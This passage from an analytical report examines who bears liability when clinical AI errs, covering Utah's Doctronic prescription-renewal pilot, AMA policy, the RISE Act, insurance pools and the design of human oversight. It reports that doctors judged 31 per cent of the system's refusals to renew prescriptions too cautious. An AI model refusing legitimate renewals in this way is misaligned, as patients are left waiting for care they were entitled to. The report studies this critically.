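Public promises to accept liability seem to be rare among makers of autonomous imaging tools. The website AI Standard of Care lists two other programs, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, that screen for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor interpreting the images. Neither vendor is publicly known to have made a promise like Digital Diagnostics'.

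### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a company testing new AI. It signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and the prescription service opened in January 2026. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the system renew existing prescriptions for any of 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

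The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against a pharmacy database, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health, and applies clinical guidelines. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. A pharmacist who has doubts can also refer the renewal to one of the company's doctors.

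The agreement originally set out three phases of review:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

Utah has since made it harder to leave the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own, and the state must approve the move to the second phase. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check only 10 per cent of cases in the second phase, far fewer than the original agreement required.

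By a standard rule of thumb, finding no errors in 250 renewals would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to 3/250, or 1.2 per cent. That would mean 120 wrong renewals in every 10,000.

The agreement's initial term ended in October 2026, and any extension was up to the state. Tanner described Doctronic as still testing renewals there late that month.

### Results so far

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases. Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When they wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal appropriate.

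At those rates, the system would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would have neither doctor's endorsement. Once doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance, patients would presumably receive those 22 renewals as well.

A renewal that a doctor questioned wasn't necessarily dangerous, and Doctronic rated the disagreements it reported to the state as a minor-to-moderate risk at most. But the figures may also overstate how well the system performed. The reviewers were the company's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a question it should have asked. The state has begun an independent review.

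In January, Fortune (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2 per cent of the time. That figure seems to come from a company study, described in the agreement, of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases, but its top diagnosis matched in only 81 per cent. Neither number measures how well the system renews prescriptions.

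The system also declined to recommend renewal in 28 per cent of cases, and doctors thought 31 per cent of those decisions were too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, says the company can tune the system to approve more. This would save some patients a wait but probably also let more wrong renewals through.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses, but the Office thought the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

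Doctors objected to the pilot anyway. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for its immediate suspension. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the program is a doctor. The state refused to suspend the pilot, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. That was a good answer for the first phase, but it will no longer apply once that review ends.

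The board's medical concern is that the system relies mainly on pharmacy records and the patient's answers, which may not show, for example, that the patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the last appointment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) accepts that a full medical record matters most for chronic disease, which the service treats. But it points out that clinicians often approve refills from a queue with limited review, and that pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from dispensing history alone. The system should therefore be compared with both the quick check patients often get now and a careful one. The state has since removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from Doctronic's list.

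### Whose name is on the prescription?

Under Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, a licensed physician is the named prescriber "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal", and each renewal counts as that physician practising medicine.

On paper, this arrangement is a nearly perfect liability sink, since the doctor answers for a decision they may never have seen. Utah's licensing division has agreed not to discipline these doctors merely for being the named prescriber, but patients can still sue them. The state says the arrangement protects patients because it puts "an accountable practitioner" behind every order.

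However, the doctor is better protected than the radiologist in the scan example. Utah requires the company to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or to self-insure, so the vendor or its insurer should pay any compensation. The system also works under a protocol set by the doctor. A doctor who designed that protocol and can change it has real control, so it is reasonable to hold them partly answerable for it. That would be much less fair to a doctor who had only lent the company a licence. Any malpractice payment on the doctor's behalf would still normally go into the national database.

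Doctronic announced its malpractice insurance in January, but in May its terms still included the claim that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The Office objected that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgment, and proposed removing the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. By June, Doctronic no longer applied either to renewals in Utah. A vendor can evidently advertise malpractice insurance while denying liability in its terms, so regulators need to read the terms as well as the announcements.

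### Could the vendor pay?

Doctronic's current terms cap its total liability for renewals at the limits of the relevant insurance but don't state the amount. The cap matters because a software fault can harm many patients in the same way, whereas a doctor's mistake usually harms one. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then chair of the AMA's board, warned that a faulty algorithm could affect millions of people before anybody noticed.

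Suppose a vendor's insurance pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year in total. It would cover a $500,000 award to one patient. If the same fault injured 20 patients and each was awarded $500,000, they would be owed $10 million, and the insurance would leave $7 million unpaid. If a court enforced a cap like Doctronic's, those patients would have to seek the rest from the named doctors or go without it.

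A self-insured company pays claims from its own money, so patients are protected only while it has enough. Even a purchased policy may cover only claims made while it is in force. If a start-up closes before a patient's injury is discovered, there might then be no insurance to cover the claim.

Utah's requirement to insure or self-insure covers every company in the program. Legion Health and August AI also renew prescriptions, Nolla Health's system may diagnose and treat mild acne, and Expect Fitness offers physical therapy exercises. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on by October 2026. These vendors accept some liability because the program requires it, so their example doesn't show that others would do so voluntarily.

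There is no known claim against Digital Diagnostics or Doctronic over an autonomous decision, so nobody can say how an insurer would respond to one or how a court would read the exclusions. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the law as not yet fully settled and advises health care providers to assess their own exposure. The first dispute over a Utah renewal might not produce a public ruling, because Doctronic's terms send most disputes to private arbitration unless the patient opts out within 30 days.

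### The standoff over hospital agents

Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI describes a standoff between hospitals and the leading AI companies over agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The two sides disagree about who will control the agents and who is responsible for them. According to Tanner, Anderson told a Newsweek summit in New York that health systems are "deeply concerned" about using agents where the risks are high. They particularly fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information. Insurance against wrong diagnoses might not cover such a breach.

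Both sides have a reasonable case. The AI company trained the model and can correct it for every customer, while the hospital may not know why an agent made a particular decision. But the hospital chooses which records an agent can open and what it may do without approval. The AMA's principle of assigning liability to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm is clear to apply when LumineticsCore misreads a good photograph, but not here, because each party controls part of the risk.

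Anderson said Utah was considering shared liability. He thinks Doctronic's insurance might be a sign that more technology companies will accept a share, particularly for semi-autonomous uses. Tanner's report gives no details of how Utah would divide liability.

The American Medical Association's demand that developers accept liability applies only to autonomous AI systems. A company could easily avoid such a rule by having a doctor approve each of its system's decisions. The company would then have a financial reason to keep that doctor in the loop even if the doctor caught almost none of the system's errors.

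## Would safe harbors, indemnities or shared insurance protect professionals fairly?

Doctors' groups, legislators and legal scholars have proposed several ways to move the cost of AI errors away from the professional who signs off. A safe harbor shields a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. An indemnity shifts the loss to another party by contract, and an insurance pool pays the patient from a common fund. Under each, someone still bears the patient's loss, so whether the protection is fair depends on who that is and whether they could have prevented the error.

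### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Suppose an AI tool causes an average of $100 of harm per case, counting the many cases with no harm. The vendor could remove $80 of that harm by spending $5 per case on testing. Alternatively, the professional could remove $50 of it by spending $40 worth of time checking the output. Assume that whoever is liable pays for all the remaining harm.

If only the professional is liable, the vendor has no reason to test. The professional spends $40 on a check to avoid $50 of liability, and the remaining $50 of harm brings the total cost to $90. If only the vendor is liable, it spends $5 on testing, and the remaining $20 of harm brings the total to $25. Adding a $40 check would then be wasteful, because it could prevent at most $20 of harm.

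The vendor doesn't have to bear the whole loss for this to work:

| Share of the loss | Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient bears everything | Nobody | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Professional 100% | Professional checks | $40 | $50 | $90 |
| Vendor 5%, professional 95% | Professional checks | $40 | $50 | $90 |
| Vendor 30%, professional 70% | Vendor tests | $5 | $20 | $25 |
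| Vendor 100% | Vendor tests | $5 | $20 | $25 |

A vendor that bears 5 per cent of the loss saves only $4 by testing, so it won't spend the $5 that testing costs. At 30 per cent it saves $24, which makes testing worthwhile. A vendor that is in theory liable for the whole loss but pays in only one case out of 20 has the same incentive as one with a 5 per cent share, so obstacles to suing vendors can discourage testing.

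These numbers are invented, and with different numbers a different rule could work better. If checking cost $2 and removed $90 of the harm, holding only the professional liable would bring the total down to $12. Court cases made up by an AI probably fit this example, because it is quick to look up whether a case exists.

### Can a contract fix it?

In principle, the parties can reach the $25 result even if the law makes only the professional's side liable. A hospital that pays for its radiologists' errors expects to lose $90 per case with an untested program and $20 with a tested one, so it would gain by paying anything less than $70 extra for the tested program. If it paid $30 extra, it would be $40 better off, and the vendor would be $25 better off after paying for the test. The economist Ronald Coase made the general point in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree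 on the cheapest precaution, whichever of them is liable.

But the bargain fails if the hospital can't tell a tested program from an untested one. A vendor could take the extra $30, skip the test and keep the $5. Hospitals that expect this won't pay extra, so honest vendors can't recover the cost of testing and stop testing. The radiologists keep checking, and the cost stays at $90. George Akerlof described the same problem in 1970 in the market for used cars, where buyers who can't identify the good cars won't pay what a good one is worth.

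A hospital that can't assess a vendor's software can still read the vendor's indemnity, which is a promise to pay. A vendor that has tested its program expects to pay out $20 per case, so it could offer the indemnity for $25, including the cost of the test. The same indemnity could cost a vendor that hadn't tested its program as much as $100 per case. A cheap and generous indemnity is therefore some evidence that the software is good.

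A vendor's indemnity doesn't change the patient's claim, and it protects the radiologist only if the contract covers individual clinicians. Standard terms seldom include such a promise, and even when they do, it can be nearly worthless if payments are capped at a low amount or the vendor can't pay.

A full indemnity could also encourage careless reliance. Suppose a check cost only $5 and halved the $20 of harm left after testing. Testing and checking would then be the cheapest arrangement, at a total of $20. But a radiologist who knows that the vendor will pay for everything has no financial reason to check, and without the check the total returns to $25. The vendor can exclude losses caused by careless review, but then the two sides may end up in court over how careful the review was.

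### The AMA's framework and policy

The AMA published a framework on clinical AI liability on 29 October 2026, presenting clear accountability as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that the framework builds on the AMA's earlier guidance on how organisations should use and govern clinical AI.

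The AMA's November policy calls for laws to shield physicians who used an AI product as intended. Under such laws, injured patients would seek compensation from the manufacturer or vendor, and possibly from the health system that required the product, instead of bringing a malpractice claim against the physician.

Bettelheim reports that one situation worrying the AMA is a program making a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may have no way to verify what information the program used. Making the physician pay for that error would plainly be unfair, but negligence law already gives physicians a good defence if no reasonable doctor could have caught it. The shield would still help by sparing the physician the stress and expense of a lawsuit.

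The shield would affect the result most where the physician could have caught the error but didn't. The misread chest scan may be such a case, if a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour. Protecting the radiologist would then be harder to justify, unless the hospital allowed too little time to read the scan properly.

Much also depends on what "as intended" means. A vendor could write instructions requiring the clinician to verify every output independently. A radiologist who missed the tumour would then arguably not have used the program as intended, and would lose the protection when they needed it. Legislators could avoid this by defining intended use themselves, or by excluding instructions that no clinician could follow at the pace the vendor advertises.

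A safe harbor could also make it less risky to agree with the program than to overrule it. It would protect a doctor who followed a wrong recommendation, but might not protect one who rejected a correct recommendation. Mock jurors already judge the doctor who rejects correct advice more harshly. The AMA's advice on state legislation recognises that doctors risk liability both for using AI and for not using it. A fair safe harbor would cover a doctor who overrode the program for reasons that made sense at the time.

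Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed 266 malpractice claims from Oregon and estimated that a safe harbor protecting doctors who followed clinical guidelines would have changed the result in only 1 per cent of them. A safe harbor for AI might apply more often, since a program can produce a recommendation for every patient, but the study is a reason not to expect too much from a safe harbor with narrow conditions.

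### What the hospital and vendor would owe

Under the November policy, hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible when the required use of a specific AI product leads to a harmful error. The AMA has opposed such requirements for years. Nashville Medical News reports that the AMA's earlier policy also objected to payers and governments making the use of AI a condition of payment, coverage or a medical licence.

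Holding the hospital liable makes sense when it chose the program and overrode its doctors' objections. But a hospital could avoid this liability by calling the program optional and then scheduling so many scans that nobody could finish without it. A court would need to look at the schedule as well as the written policy. If the hospital had to pay all damages, a doctor who noticed an obvious error and approved the report anyway would escape liability, which few patients would consider fair.

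The AMA opposes indemnification clauses that make the customer pay the vendor's share of liability. If the law made such clauses unenforceable, a hospital that could claim contribution from a vendor 30 per cent at fault would pay $700,000 of a $1 million award instead of all of it. Most US states already restrict clauses in construction contracts that make one firm pay for another's negligence. AI vendors would probably respond to such a law by raising their prices, but they would also have a reason to test their products.

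The policy's demand for compulsory vendor insurance matters most to patients. Without it, the law could protect the doctor and leave the patient to sue a start-up with no money. Even an insured vendor may be hard to sue successfully, because software defects are difficult to prove. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, says the possible defendants may also blame one another.

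Suppose patients can currently win against the doctor in 50 of every 100 such cases but could win against the vendor in only 20. Shielding doctors without changing product liability law would then leave at least 30 more patients uncompensated. The AMA's plan would be much fairer if legislators also made claims against vendors easier to prove, as the European Union has done in its new product liability rules. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor and one of Cohen's co-authors, thinks courts are well equipped to resolve the legal issues, which suggests that they might reach a fairer result without a new statute, though probably not soon.

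The AMA argues for acting now because liability slows the adoption of useful tools. In its response to the White House's AI plan, the AMA calls liability a top concern that makes physicians hesitate to use AI, and asks for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors and performance problems.

The AMA's case is weaker where it resists duties that physicians could reasonably perform. It opposed a 2022 federal proposal on discrimination by clinical algorithms. The final rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm. In the insulin example, that might only mean asking the vendor how accurate the program is for patients of different ethnic backgrounds. The AMA also wants physicians to lead any use of AI in health care, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. A physician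 who leads the use of an AI tool should at least have to ask about its known weaknesses.

Other groups support the parts of this plan that somebody else would carry out. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor their systems' performance, because hospitals can't easily find flaws in a "black box". The AMA would also have hospitals pay when they make a tool compulsory. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. AdvaMed's position is about regulation rather than who should compensate patients, but less monitoring would leave hospitals with less evidence of a fault if they later tried to recover money from a vendor.

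### The RISE Act would shield the developer

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which takes almost the opposite approach to the AMA's. If a "learned professional" such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer used an AI product to serve a client, the developer would be immune from civil liability for the product's errors. The professional would remain liable for failing to use proper care.

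To get immunity, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes things like the model's training data, test results and intended uses, and a model specification, which sets out how the developer wants the model to behave. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failures, and keep all this up to date. The developer could withhold trade secrets unrelated to safety. Reckless or fraudulent developers would get no protection.

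Lummis argues that this is not blanket immunity, because developers have to disclose information that helps professionals choose their tools. She also argues that licensed professionals already answer for the advice they give, whatever they consulted, and that developers need predictable rules to build tools for them. Her argument has some merit. A publisher of medical textbooks doesn't normally pay when a doctor misapplies a chapter, and a developer can't supervise every consultation that uses its model.

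The Act could still make professionals more of a liability sink. In the misread-scan case, the patient could no longer recover from the vendor, and the radiologist's insurer generally couldn't claim contribution from the vendor either. If the award was $1 million and the vendor was 30 per cent at fault, the radiologist's side could have to pay the vendor's $300,000 as well as its own $700,000. In states where each defendant pays only for its own share, the patient might lose the $300,000 instead.

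In the worked example, the Act would make only the professional liable, which costs $90 instead of $25. The best defence of the Act is that hospitals could pay extra for a well-tested program if the published test results let them recognise one, and the cost might then fall to $25.

That would require hospitals to understand the documents and have a better product to buy. A large hospital might employ someone who can spot thin testing in a model card, but a therapist working alone probably wouldn't. The conditions also don't require accuracy, only disclosure, so a vendor could publish mediocre results and keep its immunity. A vendor that searched less thoroughly for failures would have fewer to disclose.

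Product liability law offers a milder version of this shield through the learned-intermediary doctrine on warnings, but courts have limited it when the doctor plays little part. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) cites a 1985 Massachusetts decision about a woman who took a contraceptive pill whose patient booklet didn't mention strokes. The court refused to let the manufacturer rely on the doctrine because the prescribing doctor had a "relatively passive role". Zach Harned and colleagues, whom the article also cites, suggest that a doctor who merely passes on an AI's diagnosis would be similarly passive.

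Under the RISE Act, a developer might keep its immunity even then. A company selling directly to patients would get no immunity, so it would have good reason to put a professional between its product and the patient, whether or not that person could catch the product's errors.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that advised Lummis's office on the bill, tentatively supported it. One of his concerns was that a company could keep its specifications secret by accepting liability. A professional might welcome that result, because the company could still be sued.

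Congress had not passed the Act by early December 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Lummis did not seek re-election, so another member would have to reintroduce it. The idea is likely to return in some form because it costs the government nothing and suits developers.

If Congress adopted both the RISE Act and the AMA's shield, a patient whose doctor had used an optional tool as intended might have nobody to sue. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, has long opposed immunities and caps on damages. Many of its members earn a percentage of what their clients recover, so they have a financial interest, but on this point it largely matches the patient's.

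### Sharing the risk through a pool

In *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* (2020), Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham expect that clinicians in England and Wales would be liable for letting a system's defects reach patients. They argue that software companies should also owe patients a duty of care. As an alternative to negligence claims, they propose "risk pooling", in which clinicians and software companies share responsibility through insurance that compensates patients quickly.

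A pool protects the radiologist because the patient can be paid without a finding of negligence against the radiologist. It also avoids a long dispute between the radiologist and the vendor. David Studdert and colleagues (2006) reviewed 1,452 US malpractice claims and found that they were resolved an average of five years after the injury. For every dollar paid to patients, another 54 cents went to lawyers, experts and administration.

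A fund for AI injuries would need a rule for deciding which injuries the AI caused, and patients would still have to prove that theirs qualified. That could be difficult, since a patient with a late cancer diagnosis might have died even if the program had found the tumour at once. A pool that didn't require negligence could also attract many more claims. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined New York hospital records from 1984, found roughly eight negligent injuries for every malpractice claim. Paying more injured people is good in itself, but the pool would need more money to do it.

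The pool's fees affect whether its members take care. If every vendor pays the same fee per case, a vendor gains nothing by testing, and the harm in the worked example could return to $100. If the pool charges $20 per case for a tested program and $100 for an untested one, the vendor saves $80 in fees by spending $5 on testing. The pool would need to measure how each product performs, or at least adjust fees as claims come in. England's insurance scheme for hospital negligence already bases hospitals' contributions partly on their past claims, but a new AI product has no claims history to use.

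The United States has run a compensation pool for vaccine injuries since 1988. A vaccine tax funds it, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Injured people must apply to the programme before suing a manufacturer, and they don't have to prove negligence to receive compensation from it. Because the tax is flat, it doesn't reward manufacturers for making safer vaccines, and the government relies on regulators to keep vaccines safe. A flat fee would be riskier for clinical AI, since much of the software is exempt from FDA review.

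A compensation fund can also treat injured patients unfairly. Doctors and hospitals in Florida finance a fund for babies who suffer severe brain injuries at birth, and families who qualify generally give up the right to sue. In 2021 the *Miami Herald* and ProPublica reported that the fund had built up nearly $1.5 billion while denying or delaying care that families asked for. An AI pool run by vendors and doctors would have the same incentive to deny or delay claims, so patients would need an independent appeal or the right to go to court.

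### Treating everyone as one enterprise

*Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* proposes that the law treat the physician, the hospital and the manufacturer as a single enterprise and hold it strictly liable, so the patient wouldn't have to prove which of them was at fault. David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, had suggested a similar approach for driverless cars in 2014.

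The article cites a case in which a patient sued after a da Vinci surgical robot malfunctioned during his operation. The court barred a physician experienced in robotic surgery from testifying because he lacked technical knowledge of the machine, and the manufacturer won in 2009. Under common-enterprise liability, the patient would have had to prove that the operation injured him, but not which component had failed or why.

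The article argues that the approach would give all three parties strong incentives to take care. In the worked example, whether it does depends on how they divide the bill. If each paid a third, the vendor would test and the total would be $25. If a contract let the vendor pass its third to the hospital, the vendor would have no more reason to test than before. A law of this kind would therefore also have to restrict indemnity clauses, at least those that leave the vendor with almost nothing to pay.

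This proposal does the most for patients, but it is an odd way to protect professionals, because a radiologist who took all reasonable care would lose the defence they have today. In return, the radiologist would no longer need to be labelled negligent, and the vendor would be a party to the case from the start. An employed radiologist whose hospital paid the physician's share might well prefer that, but a self-employed one with expensive insurance might not.

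### Will insurers cover it?

Most of these plans assume that someone will sell the insurance, but insurers seem increasingly reluctant to. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported in August that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks. According to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies by November, and most policyholders hadn't checked whether they were still covered. Errors-and-omissions insurance covers mistakes in professional services, including those of many lawyers and consultants.

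Other policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that insurers are split and that this silence could lead to disputed claims. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects the new exclusions to cause coverage disputes too. If a policy excludes any loss "arising out of" the use of AI, and a radiologist misses a tumour that the AI program also missed, the insurer could argue that the AI contributed to the report, while the radiologist could argue that the loss came from an ordinary misreading.

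An insurance policy that excludes AI could be worse for professionals than anything in their vendors' contracts. A self-employed therapist with such a policy would have to pay personally for an error in an AI-drafted treatment plan. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, advises physicians to check how their malpractice insurer covers AI, according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. He also suggests that physicians and hospitals could press together for better coverage, which is more realistic for a hospital group than for a therapist working alone.

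Insurers have reason to be cautious, because a faulty program can injure thousands of people at once and there are few past claims to help them estimate the cost. But some will cover AI whose performance they can measure. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold insurance for the performance of AI models since 2018. A law requiring vendors to insure would probably bring more insurers into the market, and they would demand test results that hospitals can't get now. The law would also raise the price of untested products, possibly so much that nobody would buy them.

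### Would vendors raise prices or leave?

Vendors that accept more liability will charge more. In the worked example, a vendor that became liable would need to add at least $25 per case, and perhaps $45 if its insurer charged twice the expected $20 in claims. The hospital would still save money, because it would no longer bear $90 in checking and liability costs. A clinic that patients almost never sue would pay the higher price but save much less, so some small practices could reasonably prefer cheap software and the risk that comes with it, though their patients might disagree.

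The threat that vendors will leave the market deserves more attention. Lawsuits over a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough drove out two of its three American manufacturers in the 1980s. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Congress set up the vaccine fund in response. An AI vendor that earned $2 per scan and faced even $20 per scan in claims after testing would have to raise its price steeply or stop selling the program.

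A vendor probably should leave the market if its users won't pay enough to cover the harm its program causes. But a vendor can also leave because courts or insurers overestimate that harm. Developers of general-purpose models could respond to liability by prohibiting medical use in their terms, and some doctors would use the models anyway, without the disclosures or insurance that came with a medical product. A cap on the total a vendor must pay could keep more vendors in the market, but a public or industry fund would need to cover patients' losses above the cap.

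## What would make a sign-off requirement work?

A sign-off requirement reduces errors only if someone designs the review so that a person can do it, and then checks that it works. Most laws that require a human in the loop don't require either step. Making a vendor or an insurer pay for a missed tumour doesn't help the radiologist find it.

### The MABA-MABA trap

In 1951 Paul Fitts listed which air traffic control tasks people do better than machines, and which machines do better. Such comparisons became known as MABA-MABA, short for "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At". Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers still think this way and fall into a "MABA-MABA trap", because combining a person with an algorithm can create failures that neither would produce alone. Lawmakers add a person expecting to keep the algorithm's speed and consistency while gaining the flexibility to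 handle unusual cases, which algorithms cope with badly.

One of their examples is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and another ship, which killed ten sailors. The captain distrusted a new navigation system that kept developing faults, so he ran it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer control of the ship without realising it. People expect a human in the loop to take over from an unreliable machine, but here doing so made the accident possible.

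A reviewer with full formal authority can also fall into this trap. Many US states require doctors to consult a monitoring program before prescribing opioids and similar drugs. The company behind the software says its risk score doesn't replace the doctor's judgment. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, even though researchers worry that the software wrongly flags cancer patients as people collecting drugs from several doctors.

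### Regulating the whole system

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state what role the human should serve, consider the setting, and regulate the person, the machine and the organisation together. Their models come from railways, nuclear power and medical devices. US rules for automatic train-stopping systems require designers to allow for operators' limited memory and attention, and to give operators enough warning to act. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so they can later compare these with experience.

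Under a similar rule, the vendor of the scan reader might have to record an assumption that radiologists catch 60 per cent of its errors when they have six minutes per scan. A hospital that allowed two minutes, or measured a catch rate of 20 per cent, would know that the vendor's safety claims no longer applied.

Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act because it made nobody responsible for the human and machine as a whole. The final Act partly addresses this by placing duties on deployers. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the causes of automation bias don't match the Act's division of duties. For instance, the vendor may design a screen that makes approving easier than rejecting, and the hospital may set a quota that rewards speed, so that each choice makes the other more dangerous.

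Detailed regulation of this kind is expensive, and Crootof and colleagues accept that it won't always be worthwhile. Their regulatory models come from fields where failures can kill people. For less serious decisions, they suggest that regular audits or a right to contest the result may work better than a human in the loop.

### Should institutions have to prove that oversight works?

Crootof and colleagues take their count of more than forty oversight policies from Ben Green of the University of Michigan. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that a human must have discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

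Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies expect. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. However, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

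He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm and to blame frontline staff afterwards. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Before a government agency used an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, Green would require it to publish evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that the algorithm improves their decisions. Researchers would test the algorithm with members of the public in a laboratory, then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring it after adoption. An elected body or the public would have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on surveillance technology. Where an algorithm is trustworthy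 and the decision needs little discretion, Green would let the algorithm decide mostly on its own.

These tests could keep useful tools out of use, and Green says he wants to increase the burden on agencies. Meanwhile, people would go on making mistakes that the tools could help prevent. If a group of hospitals misses 100 tumours a year and would miss 80 with AI, delaying the AI for a year of testing means 20 more missed tumours.

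A strict requirement that reviewers catch the tool's errors could permanently block a good tool. In the lung pathology trial, pathologists caught few of the program's errors but were still more accurate with it than without it. It would be better to approve tools based on how accurate the reviewer and tool are together, and to stop anyone from presenting human review as a safeguard until they have tested it. Such tests can be fairly small, since the experiment on AI-drafted replies to patients needed only 20 doctors and 18 drafts. A therapist working alone couldn't run one, but a vendor could run one for all its customers.

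### Why approving or rejecting adds little

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify set-ups by how much a person can change the result. They borrow the idea of an oracle machine from computer science, which is a program that can stop and put a question to an outside source. Here the source is a person, and there are three main arrangements:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the person can only let the program finish or stop it.
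- In *endpoint action*, the program does its work and then hands over to the person, who completes the decision.
- In *involved interaction*, the program and the person pass the work back and forth as often as they need to.

A driver using a route planner might accept or refuse a single route, choose among several, or answer questions about the trip until the planner suggests taking the train.

Under trivial monitoring, a reviewer can release or withhold the program's answer but can't change it. If the answer is wrong, neither choice produces the right one. For example, if a radiologist who can only reject drafts catches 12 wrong scan reports, those 12 patients still have no report, and somebody has to start again.

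The power to reject is still valuable if stopping is safe. A pharmacist who refuses to dispense a dangerous dose may save the patient's life without writing a better prescription.

A reviewer's formal power also doesn't show how much they contribute. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Chiodo and colleagues treat the lender's role in this case as trivial monitoring that looked like endpoint action, because its staff considered only the score.

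They recommend endpoint action as a minimum and involved interaction where possible. A radiologist might ask the program to compare the scan with last year's, or to look again at one area. The drawback is that after a long exchange, nobody may be able to tell whose contribution caused the error. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could then divide liability, as Britain's highest court did in 2006 when workers exposed to asbestos by several employers couldn't prove which one had caused their cancer. (Parliament reversed that ruling for mesothelioma within months, so that victims could recover everything from any one employer.)

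Involved interaction can fail too. Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five groups: the AI itself, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside circumstances such as laws. The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral, where the alarm system was automated but not AI, combined several of these. The alarm didn't tell staff exactly where the fire was. The employee on duty was on his third day, and the guard he sent climbed to the wrong attic. French practice was for a person to confirm a fire before calling the fire brigade, and confirming this one took more than 30 minutes. Better training for the guard would have fixed only part of the problem.

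### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

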